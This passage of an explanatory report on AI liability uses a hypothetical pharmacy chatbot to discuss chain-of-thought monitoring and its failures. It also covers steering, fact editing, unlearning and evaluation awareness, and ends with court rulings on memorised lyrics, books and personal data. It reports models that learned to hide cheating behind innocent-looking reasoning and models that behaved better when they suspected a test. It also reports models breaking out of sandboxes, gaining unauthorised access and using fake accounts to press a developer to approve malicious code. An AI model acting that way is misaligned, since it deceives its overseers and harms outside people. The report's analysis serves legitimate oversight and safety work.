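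The trend is not uniform. Google DeepMind calls its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models but still finds its reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic's audits continue to find unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. Most of these evaluations are the companies' own, and their methods differ. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the Institute's own researchers, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

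A model's written reasoning may not be a useful explanation, even when the model cannot do the task without writing it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports such failures in models with up to 31 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence without meaning to. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers penalised a model during training whenever a monitor flagged its reasoning. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while it kept cheating. For this reason, the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers not to train models' reasoning to "look nice" if they can avoid it. A court should therefore ask how the developer trained the reasoning before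 relying on the fact that it looks innocent.

### What an agent read, planned and did

An agent's log usually combines records that differ in reliability. If the pharmacy's chatbot looks up a leaflet, the surrounding software records the request, the leaflet returned and the time. This record does not depend on the model describing its own actions accurately. The chain of thought may contain the only record that the model planned to check the strength. If the chain of thought includes "I have checked the leaflet" but the software recorded no request, the expert should rely on the software's record.

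She would also need the agent's instructions. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models on tasks that required them to stay faithful to a source text, which sometimes conflicted with their training. A Claude model often argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. Its reasoning looked responsible to anyone who had not seen the user's request. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without saying so.

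A model's written reasoning sometimes needs interpreting. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI, in a report on one incident, printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the reasoning of some of its agents, presumably because readers would not have understood the original. Opposing experts could disagree about such interpretations. Claimants may also struggle to get the raw text, since developers worry that competitors could train models on it and that it may contain dangerous information.

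### A witness explaining her motives

People are also unreliable about their own reasons, yet courts let witnesses testify about their motives. Barez and colleagues cite the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who showed in 1977 that people often give plausible but wrong explanations of their choices. In patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated, the hemisphere that controls speech invented reasons for actions the other had started.

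Barez and colleagues give three reasons for holding models to a higher standard than people. Lawyers can check a person's account against documents and other direct evidence, but people often accept a model's chain of thought without checking it. Training can teach a model to keep its real objectives out of its text, and people don't normally undergo such training. Researchers are also allowed to look inside a model, while the law restricts attempts to read a person's mind.

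The first of these is a criticism of how people use the text, and a court could remedy it by demanding the logs and the reruns. A model is in one respect easier to test than a witness, because an expert can run the same question on the same weights a thousand times with one word changed. But a model faces no penalty comparable to the prison sentence a witness risks by lying under oath.

A witness's motives also matter in law in a way that a model's do not. A court may need to know why a person acted to decide whether she meant to deceive. A negligence claim over the dose depends on what the developer knew and did, not on any motive the model might have had.

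### What the text could prove

If the log is authentic and complete, it proves that the model wrote "25 mg per ml" before it gave the dose. If the log also contains the customer's message, it may be enough to refute a claim that she typed the wrong strength. The claimant would still need a rerun or other independent evidence to prove that the strength the model wrote caused its answer.

A model's written reasoning may be most valuable as evidence of what the developer could have noticed. If the same wrong strength had appeared in 300 stored notes during the month before the injury, a simple search would have found it, whether or not the notes were faithful. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI said that its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. A claimant could cite that as evidence that a precaution was available.

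Barez and colleagues worry that developers will use research like theirs to disclaim responsibility for misleading explanations. They reply that once it is widely known that these explanations are unreliable, the unreliability is a foreseeable risk, which providers should disclose and reduce. They leave the details of liability to others, but their reply fits ordinary negligence law. A pharmacy chatbot that displays its reasoning encourages customers to trust the dose it gives, and a developer that knows the reasoning may be unfaithful can foresee that some will trust it too much.

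## How far can developers steer a model without understanding it?

The developer can make the pharmacy's chatbot give fewer wrong doses without finding out why it gives them. The developer can change the training, the instructions or the filters, then count the errors again. Developers control their models mostly in this way. Orgad and colleagues, who want interpretability research to be more useful in practice, acknowledge that alignment (making models behave as people intend) still relies on choosing data and on fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples.

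The table lists the main means of control in the order in which they act.

| Means of control | What the developer must know about the network's internals | How to measure the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Nothing | Train models with and without the data and compare them |
| Training on preferred behaviour | Nothing, though the algorithm uses the weights | Failure rate on new questions, before and after |
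| Instructions | Nothing | Same questions, with and without the instructions |
| Input and output filters | Usually nothing, though some filters read activations | Share of harmful exchanges caught and of harmless ones blocked |
| Limits on tools and access | Nothing | Share of test runs in which the model oversteps the limits |
| Withdrawal | Nothing | Time until the last copy stops answering |

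### Data and training

A developer first chooses its model's training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions removing duplicates and using classifiers to filter the text. The pharmacy's developer could add leaflets about the stronger medicine and drop outdated pages about the weaker one. The clearest test of the effect would be to train two models that differ only in this part of their data, but few companies could afford that for their largest models. Influence functions, a cheaper method, use the model's weights to estimate how much each training example contributed to a result. Orgad and colleagues cite a robotics study that used them to find harmful examples and got state-of-the-art results with 33 per cent of the original data.

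In post-training, the algorithm needs a score S for the model's answers. For every weight w, it calculates how S would change if w changed slightly, and then takes a small step of size η in the direction that improves the score:

w ← w + η · ∂S/∂w

Training adjusts billions of weights without anyone having to know what any of them does. But the same weights serve other tasks, so training that corrects one behaviour can disturb another. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it was somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. A developer therefore has to repeat its old tests after each round of training, including tests of behaviour it did not mean to change.

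### Instructions and filters

Standing instructions are the easiest control to change. The pharmacy could tell the chatbot to ask for the strength on the label and repeat it before giving a dose. Anthropic found that the safety instructions it gives Mythos 5.1 on its own website improved the model's handling of harmful requests in single exchanges and longer conversations. A company that builds a product on the model may write different instructions, so the developer's test results may not apply to that product. A model can also fail to follow an instruction, which is why developers add filters that work separately from the model.

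Filters can make a large difference without changing a model's weights. Anthropic offers one model under two names, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

Suppose the pharmacy's filter catches 90 per cent of wrong doses and wrongly stops 2 per cent of correct ones. If 4,000 out of a million answers were wrong, the filter would stop 3,600 of them and let 400 through. It would also stop about 19,900 correct answers, more than five for every error it caught. The developer could make the filter less sensitive so that fewer customers are delayed, but more wrong doses would get through.

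Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old. That could be true if most of the requests the filter no longer blocks are harmless. But a count of blocked requests cannot show how well a filter protects people, because it does not show how many harmful requests the filter still catches.

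Testers can measure how well safeguards resist deliberate misuse by timing how long experts need to defeat them. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government reports that this time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested remained vulnerable. The woman with the wrong dose was not trying to defeat the safeguards, so her lawyers would care more about the filter's error rate on honest questions.

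### Access and withdrawal

Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. A sound sandbox limits the damage even if training and instructions fail, but it depends on ordinary computer security. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet.

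In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Correcting the models' faults may require much research, but an engineer could have corrected the network settings without knowing anything about the models' internals. Developers therefore also control an agent by choosing where it runs, and a company that connects an agent to the wrong network cannot blame that mistake on the difficulty of interpreting the model's weights.

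AISI deliberately allowed internet access in a test of Claude Mythos 5, with the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one incident, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in such tests.

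Only withdrawing a model reduces its failures to zero. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can stop answering requests, but it cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded. A developer can also withdraw a model from a single use. For instance, when Fable's filter blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The pharmacy could send every dosage question to a pharmacist and keep the chatbot for questions about opening hours.

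### Steering vectors

Researchers can also intervene directly in a network's calculations. Suppose the developer wants the chatbot to refer more dosage questions to a pharmacist. It collects the activations h from one layer during 200 cautious answers and 200 overconfident ones, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(h, cautious) − mean(h, overconfident)

The result, v, is a steering vector. While the model answers a customer, the software replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the steering. With a moderate α, the chatbot might refer the doubtful cases. If α is high, it might refer even a customer who only asks when the shop closes. The developer chooses α by trying several values and counting the referrals.

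The method requires access to the activations but little understanding of them, since developers don't have to explain how the network uses v. Its side effects come from overlap between directions. Suppose another direction u, of length 1, tracks whether the customer is writing in German. Steering changes the reading along u by α(u · v), which is zero only if u and v are perpendicular. A network that represents more concepts than it has neurons cannot give them all perpendicular directions, so steering towards caution may also affect the language of the answer.

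In May 2024, Anthropic let the public try a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with a strongly amplified feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. This showed that the feature influenced the output, but few customers would want such a model for ordinary work. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that Orgad and colleagues cite, prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

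### Editing a stored fact

Suppose the manufacturer stops selling the weaker bottle, and the developer wants the model to associate the medicine only with 50 mg per ml. Part of each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. If the medicine's name produces the input k, the output is Wk, which here leads to "25". The developer first finds an output v* that leads to "50" and then changes the matrix:

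W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. For any other input x, the output changes by (v* − Wk) multiplied by (kᵀx)/(kᵀk). If this ratio is 0.3 for a second medicine with a similar name, its output changes by 30 per cent as much as the first medicine's, and the chatbot may start getting the second medicine's strength wrong. ROME, a well-known editing method, uses a refined formula that changes the outputs for common inputs less.

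A careful editor would therefore ask the edited model about the medicine in several wordings and check that its answers about other medicines had not changed. She would also check what follows from the new fact, because the model might state the new strength correctly but still give the old volume if the volume depends on an association elsewhere in the network.

### Locating a mechanism and changing it

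One way to choose which layer to edit is to look for the one that stores the fact. Researchers searched for such layers using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They disrupted the input for the subject of a sentence, such as the Eiffel Tower, then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer. This work helped motivate ROME and a related method, MEMIT, which can edit many facts at once.

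In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that facts are best edited where causal tracing locates them. They edited facts at different layers and found that the best layer to edit was essentially unrelated to the one causal tracing identified. The result held for other ways of locating facts, other editing methods and other models. The correlation was strongest in "Fact Forcing", a variant of the editing task in which the edit has to make the model give the right answer even though its input has been disrupted, much as in causal tracing.

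Developers can sometimes correct a model's output without changing the part that holds the error, because a later layer in a network can override what an earlier one supplied. Similarly, if a hospital's computer holds a wrong dose, staff may protect the patient by correcting the record, the printed label or the instructions on the ward, although only the record contains the original mistake. Locating a mechanism doesn't guarantee control either. When an engineer disables it, a backup may produce the same answer, or the model may lose a function that the developer wants to keep.

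Hase and colleagues studied models that are small by current standards, and their results leave open the possibility that understanding a network helps developers change it. Orgad and colleagues list later editing methods that use sparse autoencoders, and a 2024 training method that disturbs a model's internal representations to remove hidden triggers for bad behaviour. They expect targeted repairs to become one of the field's most useful products but describe them as "not yet fully practical". Locating a fault can also help indirectly. One tool's output suggested why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian and led researchers to faulty training examples, which a developer can remove without editing any particular layer.

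An expert's testimony that a certain layer of the model caused the wrong dose would not establish that the developer could have corrected the error by changing that layer. The claimant would still need an experiment showing that some change reduced the errors. A developer might also have had an effective fix available without ever locating the cause.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge or an ability from a trained model. A common approach uses two sets of text, one to forget and one to retain. If L is the model's prediction error on each set, training minimises

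L(retain) − λL(forget)

The minus sign rewards worse predictions on the text to be forgotten, and λ sets how much this counts. The developer then tests the model on both sets. If the model has lost the relevant knowledge, it should score about 25 per cent on four-option multiple-choice questions from the set to be forgotten, and its score on the other set should not change.

A low score after unlearning shows that the model did not produce the information in the test, but the information may still be present in its activations. Unlearning can also remove useful information. If the developer made the model forget what dose of a medicine is poisonous, the pharmacy's chatbot could no longer warn a customer who had taken too much. A filter that considers the question may therefore suit the pharmacy better, even though it leaves the knowledge in the model.

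### Current failure rates, and models that recognise tests

Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and Pogorelec covered the results in November 2026. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5 and 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5. Anthropic could measure the drop between the two Mythos models without a complete explanation of either.

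The figures are hard to interpret because Mythos 5.2 often recognises tests. In one AISI test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Researchers call this evaluation awareness, a term that need not imply consciousness. If a model behaves better when its input looks like a test, the measured failure rate will be lower than the rate in real use.

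A calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 per cent of scenarios and fails in 2 per cent of those, but fails in 30 per cent of the scenarios where it suspects nothing. Its overall failure rate would be

0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 30% ≈ 3.1%

A model that failed in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, whether or not it showed signs of suspicion, would get the same overall result. A developer should therefore report how its model behaved with and without those signs, as well as the average. This example is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because the 96 per cent and the 3.1 per cent come from different tests.

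A model's text doesn't reliably show whether it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but said so in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. As with any probe, this doesn't show whether the difference affects the model's behaviour.

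Anthropic examined how far awareness of being tested shaped Mythos 5.2's choices. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge scored the effect. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that 43 per cent of the transcripts reached the level at which awareness shaped a substantive choice, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimated whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

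Experiments that change the prompt give better evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, then added a line to the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The comparison is based on a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

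Test results can also be too pessimistic. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. In the tests, an agent doing a long task met a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it an objective for the test changed the results substantially. The results moved in one direction when the stated objective was right and in the other when it was wrong. This may be compatible with peralice's result, since the line peralice added also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

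This uncertainty also affects claims that newer models behave better. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in their investigation of the fake-accounts incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Developers could help settle such disputes by comparing test results with records of real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. They could also use a steering vector to weaken a model's representation of being tested and see whether the model then fails more often.

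### One in a million, a billion times

A very low failure rate can still produce many failures. If one conversation in a million goes seriously wrong, a billion conversations will produce about

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 failures

Making the failure ten times rarer would still leave about 100.

Tests before release are usually too small to find failures this rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million independent tests without a failure. If its method of spotting failures missed half of them, the developer would need six million. AISI treats its counts of models' attempts to cheat as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some.

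Once the model is in use, at a billion conversations a year, a failure rate of one in a million means about 19 failures a week. Even if complaints and monitoring revealed only one in ten, the developer would learn of about two a week. It could then look for a pattern and test a remedy, so it may be much better able to prevent the failure a month after release than on the first day.

An incident rate also depends on which runs or transcripts are counted. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 overstepped its limits in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. Anthropic first found three incidents of unauthorised access among roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed its models could have reached the internet, or about one in 47,000. It then found a fourth in transcripts that the first scan had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It found no others as serious, so the rate fell to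 about one in 120 million. But the wider collection included many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, where such an incident was much less likely.

These figures cover different models and conditions, so they do not measure one underlying rate. They vary enough that lawyers could choose a flattering or a damaging one. The useful figure for the pharmacy's customer is how often the chatbot answers wrongly when asked about medicines that come in two strengths. Including millions of conversations about opening hours would make the chatbot look safer without protecting her.

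### "We could not prevent it"

AISI states that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. A developer that says "we could not prevent it" is therefore right if it means that it could not have ruled out every failure. But it may still have been able to make such failures rarer.

Suppose a model causes 1,000 failures a year, and tests show that an available filter would stop 600 of them without serious side effects. The developer could have prevented most of the failures, though not all. Which claimants the filter would have protected is a separate question of causation. Whether leaving it out was a breach depends on its cost and the harm it would have avoided.

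Evidence of what the developer could have done must show what was possible when it released the model. Mythos 5.2 overstepped a weakened sandbox much less often than Mythos 5, which is evidence that a lower rate is possible now but does not prove that Anthropic knew how to achieve it when it released Mythos 5. Tests of the earlier model with different instructions, filters or training would be more informative, as would records of which measures the company considered and why it rejected them.

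The developer's claim that nobody knew how to prevent the failures is strongest if it tried the known measures, none of them reduced the failures, and it can show the results. It could still have withdrawn the model, so the dispute would then be about whether it should have released the model at all. If the pharmacy's developer had never counted dosage errors with and without a filter, it would have no evidence that the woman's injury was one that nobody knew how to prevent.

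## What have courts and regulators decided about what a model's weights contain?

What a model's weights contain can decide a copyright case, because making an unauthorised copy may be an infringement even if nobody ever reads it. If the weights contain a song, everyone who stores the model also stores a copy of the song. Data protection law raises a similar question about whether the weights contain facts about real people. A customer who sues over a wrong dose, by contrast, has to prove what the developer did but doesn't have to prove what the weights contain.

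In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart and reached opposite conclusions on whether a model's weights were an infringing copy of works in its training data.

### Lyrics and melodies in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models had learned patterns and stored no lyrics, and that users were responsible for the output they prompted. On 11 November 2025, Munich Regional Court I decided largely in GEMA's favour. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court found reproductions of the lyrics in the model itself and separate reproductions in its answers.

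According to the law firm CMS, it was enough for the judges that the model could produce recognisable lyrics when prompted, even though the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters. The judges inferred what the weights contained by comparing the lyrics with the outputs, which were too long and too similar to match by chance. They also held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the answers. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, they reasoned that OpenAI had chosen the training data and had designed, trained and operated the models, while users had typed only simple prompts.

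The same chamber went further on 31 July 2026, in a case against the music generator Suno that Conventus Law describes. GEMA had entered the lyrics, title and style of six songs, repeating identical prompts between 4 and 176 times, and Suno's outputs reproduced the original melodies. Suno objected that its parameters could not hold even 1 per cent of the training data. The court answered that GEMA was complaining about only six songs, and that models tend to retain works that appear often in their training data. It compared the model's imprecise storage to an MP3 file, which drops details that people cannot hear.

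The prompts contained no melody, so the court concluded that the melodies had come from Suno's model. Repeating a prompt did not change that conclusion, because the same input and weights always give the same probabilities. The court refused to commission an expert because Suno had not addressed the published research on memorisation or offered another explanation.

An exception in EU law lets developers copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis that looks for patterns). The Munich court accepted that the exception can cover the preparation of training data, but not works that remain in the weights. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) took the OpenAI judgment to mean that developers may train on protected works as long as the model does not memorise them. In the later Suno case, the court added that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover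 training on protected works at all. On that reasoning, a developer's inability to control what its model memorises removes a defence instead of providing one.

Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that the OpenAI judgment misunderstands machine learning and wrongly labels memorisation as reproduction. Nobody can read lyrics directly in a model's weights, but nobody can read a song in the raw bytes of an MP3 file either. A prompt that names only a song's title also cannot supply its lyrics. The objection is stronger when the user's prompt contains much of the text.

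### Photographs in London

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on Getty's photographs. During the trial Getty dropped its main copyright claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still claimed secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" made elsewhere. Getty argued that the weights were such a copy because making them in the UK would have infringed its copyright.

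Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim on 4 November 2025. She accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an "article" under the statute, but held that an infringing copy must contain, or have once contained, a copy of the work. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) reports that, on the evidence, the weights had never contained one.

Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim, over generated images that bore its watermarks. The judge held Stability responsible for the watermarks, rather than the user who had typed the prompt (Keeling, 2025, *Getty Image Loses Copyright Infringement Claim Against Stability AI*). The London and Munich courts disagreed about the weights but took a similar view of who is responsible for the output.

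### The evidence, the statute or the kind of model?

Most of the difference comes from the evidence. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. The English judge therefore did not have to decide whether a memorised work is a copy. GEMA claimed that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics and had outputs to prove it.

The statutes also differ, since EU law prohibits reproduction "in any form", while Getty had to rely on a rule about imported articles. But English law also treats storing a work electronically as copying, so a claimant with evidence like GEMA's could bring a different claim from Getty's if the model were stored on an English server.

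The kind of model probably matters less. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 500 images from each of the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data, and recovered about a hundred of the training pictures. Image generators can therefore memorise pictures, though this one did so rarely. Getty would have had to show that the model had memorised one of Getty's own photographs.

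### The appeals and the EU Court of Justice

Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists an appeal in the OpenAI case as pending, and Conventus Law expected Suno to appeal too. Getty has permission to appeal and, according to Tobitt (2025), argues that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy. If the Court of Appeal agrees, a model could infringe because of how its developer made it, and the contents of its weights would matter much less.

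The EU Court of Justice has not yet ruled in its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, which concerns a Hungarian publisher's news articles and Google's chatbot Gemini. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026. He considers the questions about training inadmissible, partly because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on these articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He adds that the text and data mining exception generally permits training, but warns that some of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

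Szpunar concentrates on articles that Gemini retrieves from the web while answering, and which it can repeat without having memorised. He would hold the provider responsible for infringing answers if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. The second test depends on the provider's precautions, whereas the Munich court placed the whole risk of memorisation on the provider. If the Court of Justice follows his advice, it will decide the case without ruling on what weights contain.

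### Measuring memorisation from outside

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives a definition of memorisation that lawyers can use. A model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that data from the model.

Researchers can test for this without examining the network's internal calculations. They give the model the start of a passage and record the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. For a continuation of 50 tokens, the probability of getting all of it right is

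P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

where each p is the probability of the correct token, given the prompt and all the correct tokens before it. If every p is 0.99, P is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. If every p is 0.9, P is only about 0.5 per cent, so the model would reproduce the passage about once in 200 attempts.

Even a P of 0.5 per cent is strong evidence of memorisation. If the passage were new to the model and each correct token had a probability of 0.3, P would be about 7 in 10²⁷, and no realistic number of attempts would produce the passage. With a P of 0.5 per cent, 176 attempts have about a 60 per cent chance of producing it at least once. A claimant who needed many attempts may therefore still have proved that the model memorised the text. The calculation applies only loosely to Suno, because two melodies can be recognisably the same without being identical.

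The number of attempts matters more when a claim depends on how easily the public can access the work. The Suno court rejected one of GEMA's claims because users who might need 176 attempts to get a song could not access it whenever they chose. The lyrics in the OpenAI case were much easier to obtain. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the probabilities of the memorised tokens were "often close to 100%".

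The measurement can mislead in both directions. A list of the months gets a high score because it is predictable, so researchers need to compare their results with similar passages that the model cannot have seen. A low score shows only that this particular prompt did not work. Anyone can calculate the probabilities for a model whose weights are public. But most commercial developers reveal few or no probabilities, so outsiders have to generate text repeatedly and count the matches.

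### How much of a book?

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, first published in May 2025, Cooper, the law professor Mark Lemley and colleagues applied this method to whole books. They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens and used the first 50 tokens of each as the prompt. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens exactly for 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book, compared with 4.4 per cent for an earlier Llama model of similar size. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who has sued Meta, the figure for Llama 3.1 70B was 0.13 per cent.

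The 2026 version of *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues) covers 200 books. It reports that memorisation varies enormously between models and between books, and that in extreme cases the researchers could generate an entire book almost verbatim. An average over all the training data would be of very little use to a court, because each author has to prove that the model copied her own book.

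Commercial chatbots have also reproduced books. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported extracting 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from Grok 3, without having to bypass safeguards. They extracted 95.8 per cent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after 4 per cent. They used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorised. GPT-4.1's weights may contain much more of the book than the 4 per cent extracted.

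More than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI and copyright are pending in American courts. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, predict that judges will find a copy of a work in a model only if the work is easy to extract. They consider this unsatisfactory as policy but the most likely outcome under current law. Whether a model legally contains a copy would then depend partly on extraction technique, since a text that is hard to extract today may be easy to extract once someone finds a better prompt.

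### Personal data

Suppose again that the pharmacy's chatbot falsely says that a named pharmacist lost her licence. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company to correct or erase personal data about them. If the weights contain her personal data, she may be able to demand a change to the model itself. Otherwise she can demand only that the company deal with the output.

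In July 2024, the Hamburg data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and retains only statistical relationships between them, and that these do not relate to an identifiable person. People would therefore have rights over personal data in a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model. The authority also concluded that unlawful training does not in itself make later use of the model unlawful.

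In Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, said that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set from it and very unlikely that ordinary queries would reveal that data. Authorities must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, and they assess the model's documentation and its resistance to attacks. If a developer trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, the unlawful training may affect whether another company can lawfully use it.

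The Board's approach fits the technical evidence better, since the book studies show that how much a model retains depends on the model and the text. However, personal facts are harder to test for than passages from a book, because a model can guess a short fact correctly by chance. One correct birthday for a private individual proves little, but a model that gives the right birthday for 40 people out of 100 has almost certainly retained the dates, since random guessing would on average get fewer than one right. The accusation against the pharmacist is invented, so there may be no training document to extract, and a model could pass the Board's test and still defame her.

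### What internal evidence could add

The parties in the copyright cases argued mainly from outputs, token probabilities and training data. As far as the published accounts show, nobody traced circuits inside the models. GEMA did not need to, because a long match between an output and a protected text is good evidence that the model retained the text, whatever the mechanism.

Access to the weights would help a claimant when a filter hides what the model has memorised. An expert could calculate the probability that the model would produce a passage without getting the product to display it. This would require hardly any interpretability research. A developer that blames the user's prompt can also test that claim more simply than by examining circuits. Suno could have trained a small comparison model without the six songs and given it the same prompts. If the melodies had still appeared, GEMA's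 inference would have failed.

Interpretability research bears more directly on the Hamburg authority's reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues found features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that connected Michael Jordan's name with basketball, and others that distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing in a network relates to an identifiable person. But they would not settle a case under the Board's test, which depends on whether anyone could realistically extract the information.

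Evidence about a model's internals might be most useful after a claimant has won. In the Munich court's view, an output filter can stop ChatGPT from displaying a song but leaves the reproduction in the weights. According to Hogan Lovells, the order against OpenAI covers storage on infrastructure in Germany, so the company might comply in part by hosting the model elsewhere. If OpenAI instead tried to remove the lyrics from the model, it would have to show that they were gone, which current interpretability tools cannot prove. So a court would probably have to specify which prompts to try, how many times to try them, and how close a match would count as a breach.

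## How can a claimant prove fault, defect or causation when nobody can explain the output?

In the copyright cases, the output itself was strong evidence, because a long match with a song is hard to explain unless the model has retained the song. The pharmacy's customer also has the output, in a chat log where she named the stronger bottle and got the volume for the weaker one. But to win damages, she has to prove causation and either fault or a defect, as well as the wrong answer.

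### Fault: accidents that speak for themselves

In Byrne v Boadle (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse in Liverpool and hit a man in the street. He could not say what anyone inside had done wrong. The court still ruled in his favour, because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless. Lawyers call this kind of inference *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself".

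American courts use two versions of the rule. Under the older one, the defendant must have had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks this version would be of little use in AI cases, because control does not show whether a developer was careful. He prefers the version in the Third Restatement, under which the accident must be of a type that ordinarily happens because a class of people that includes the defendant was negligent.

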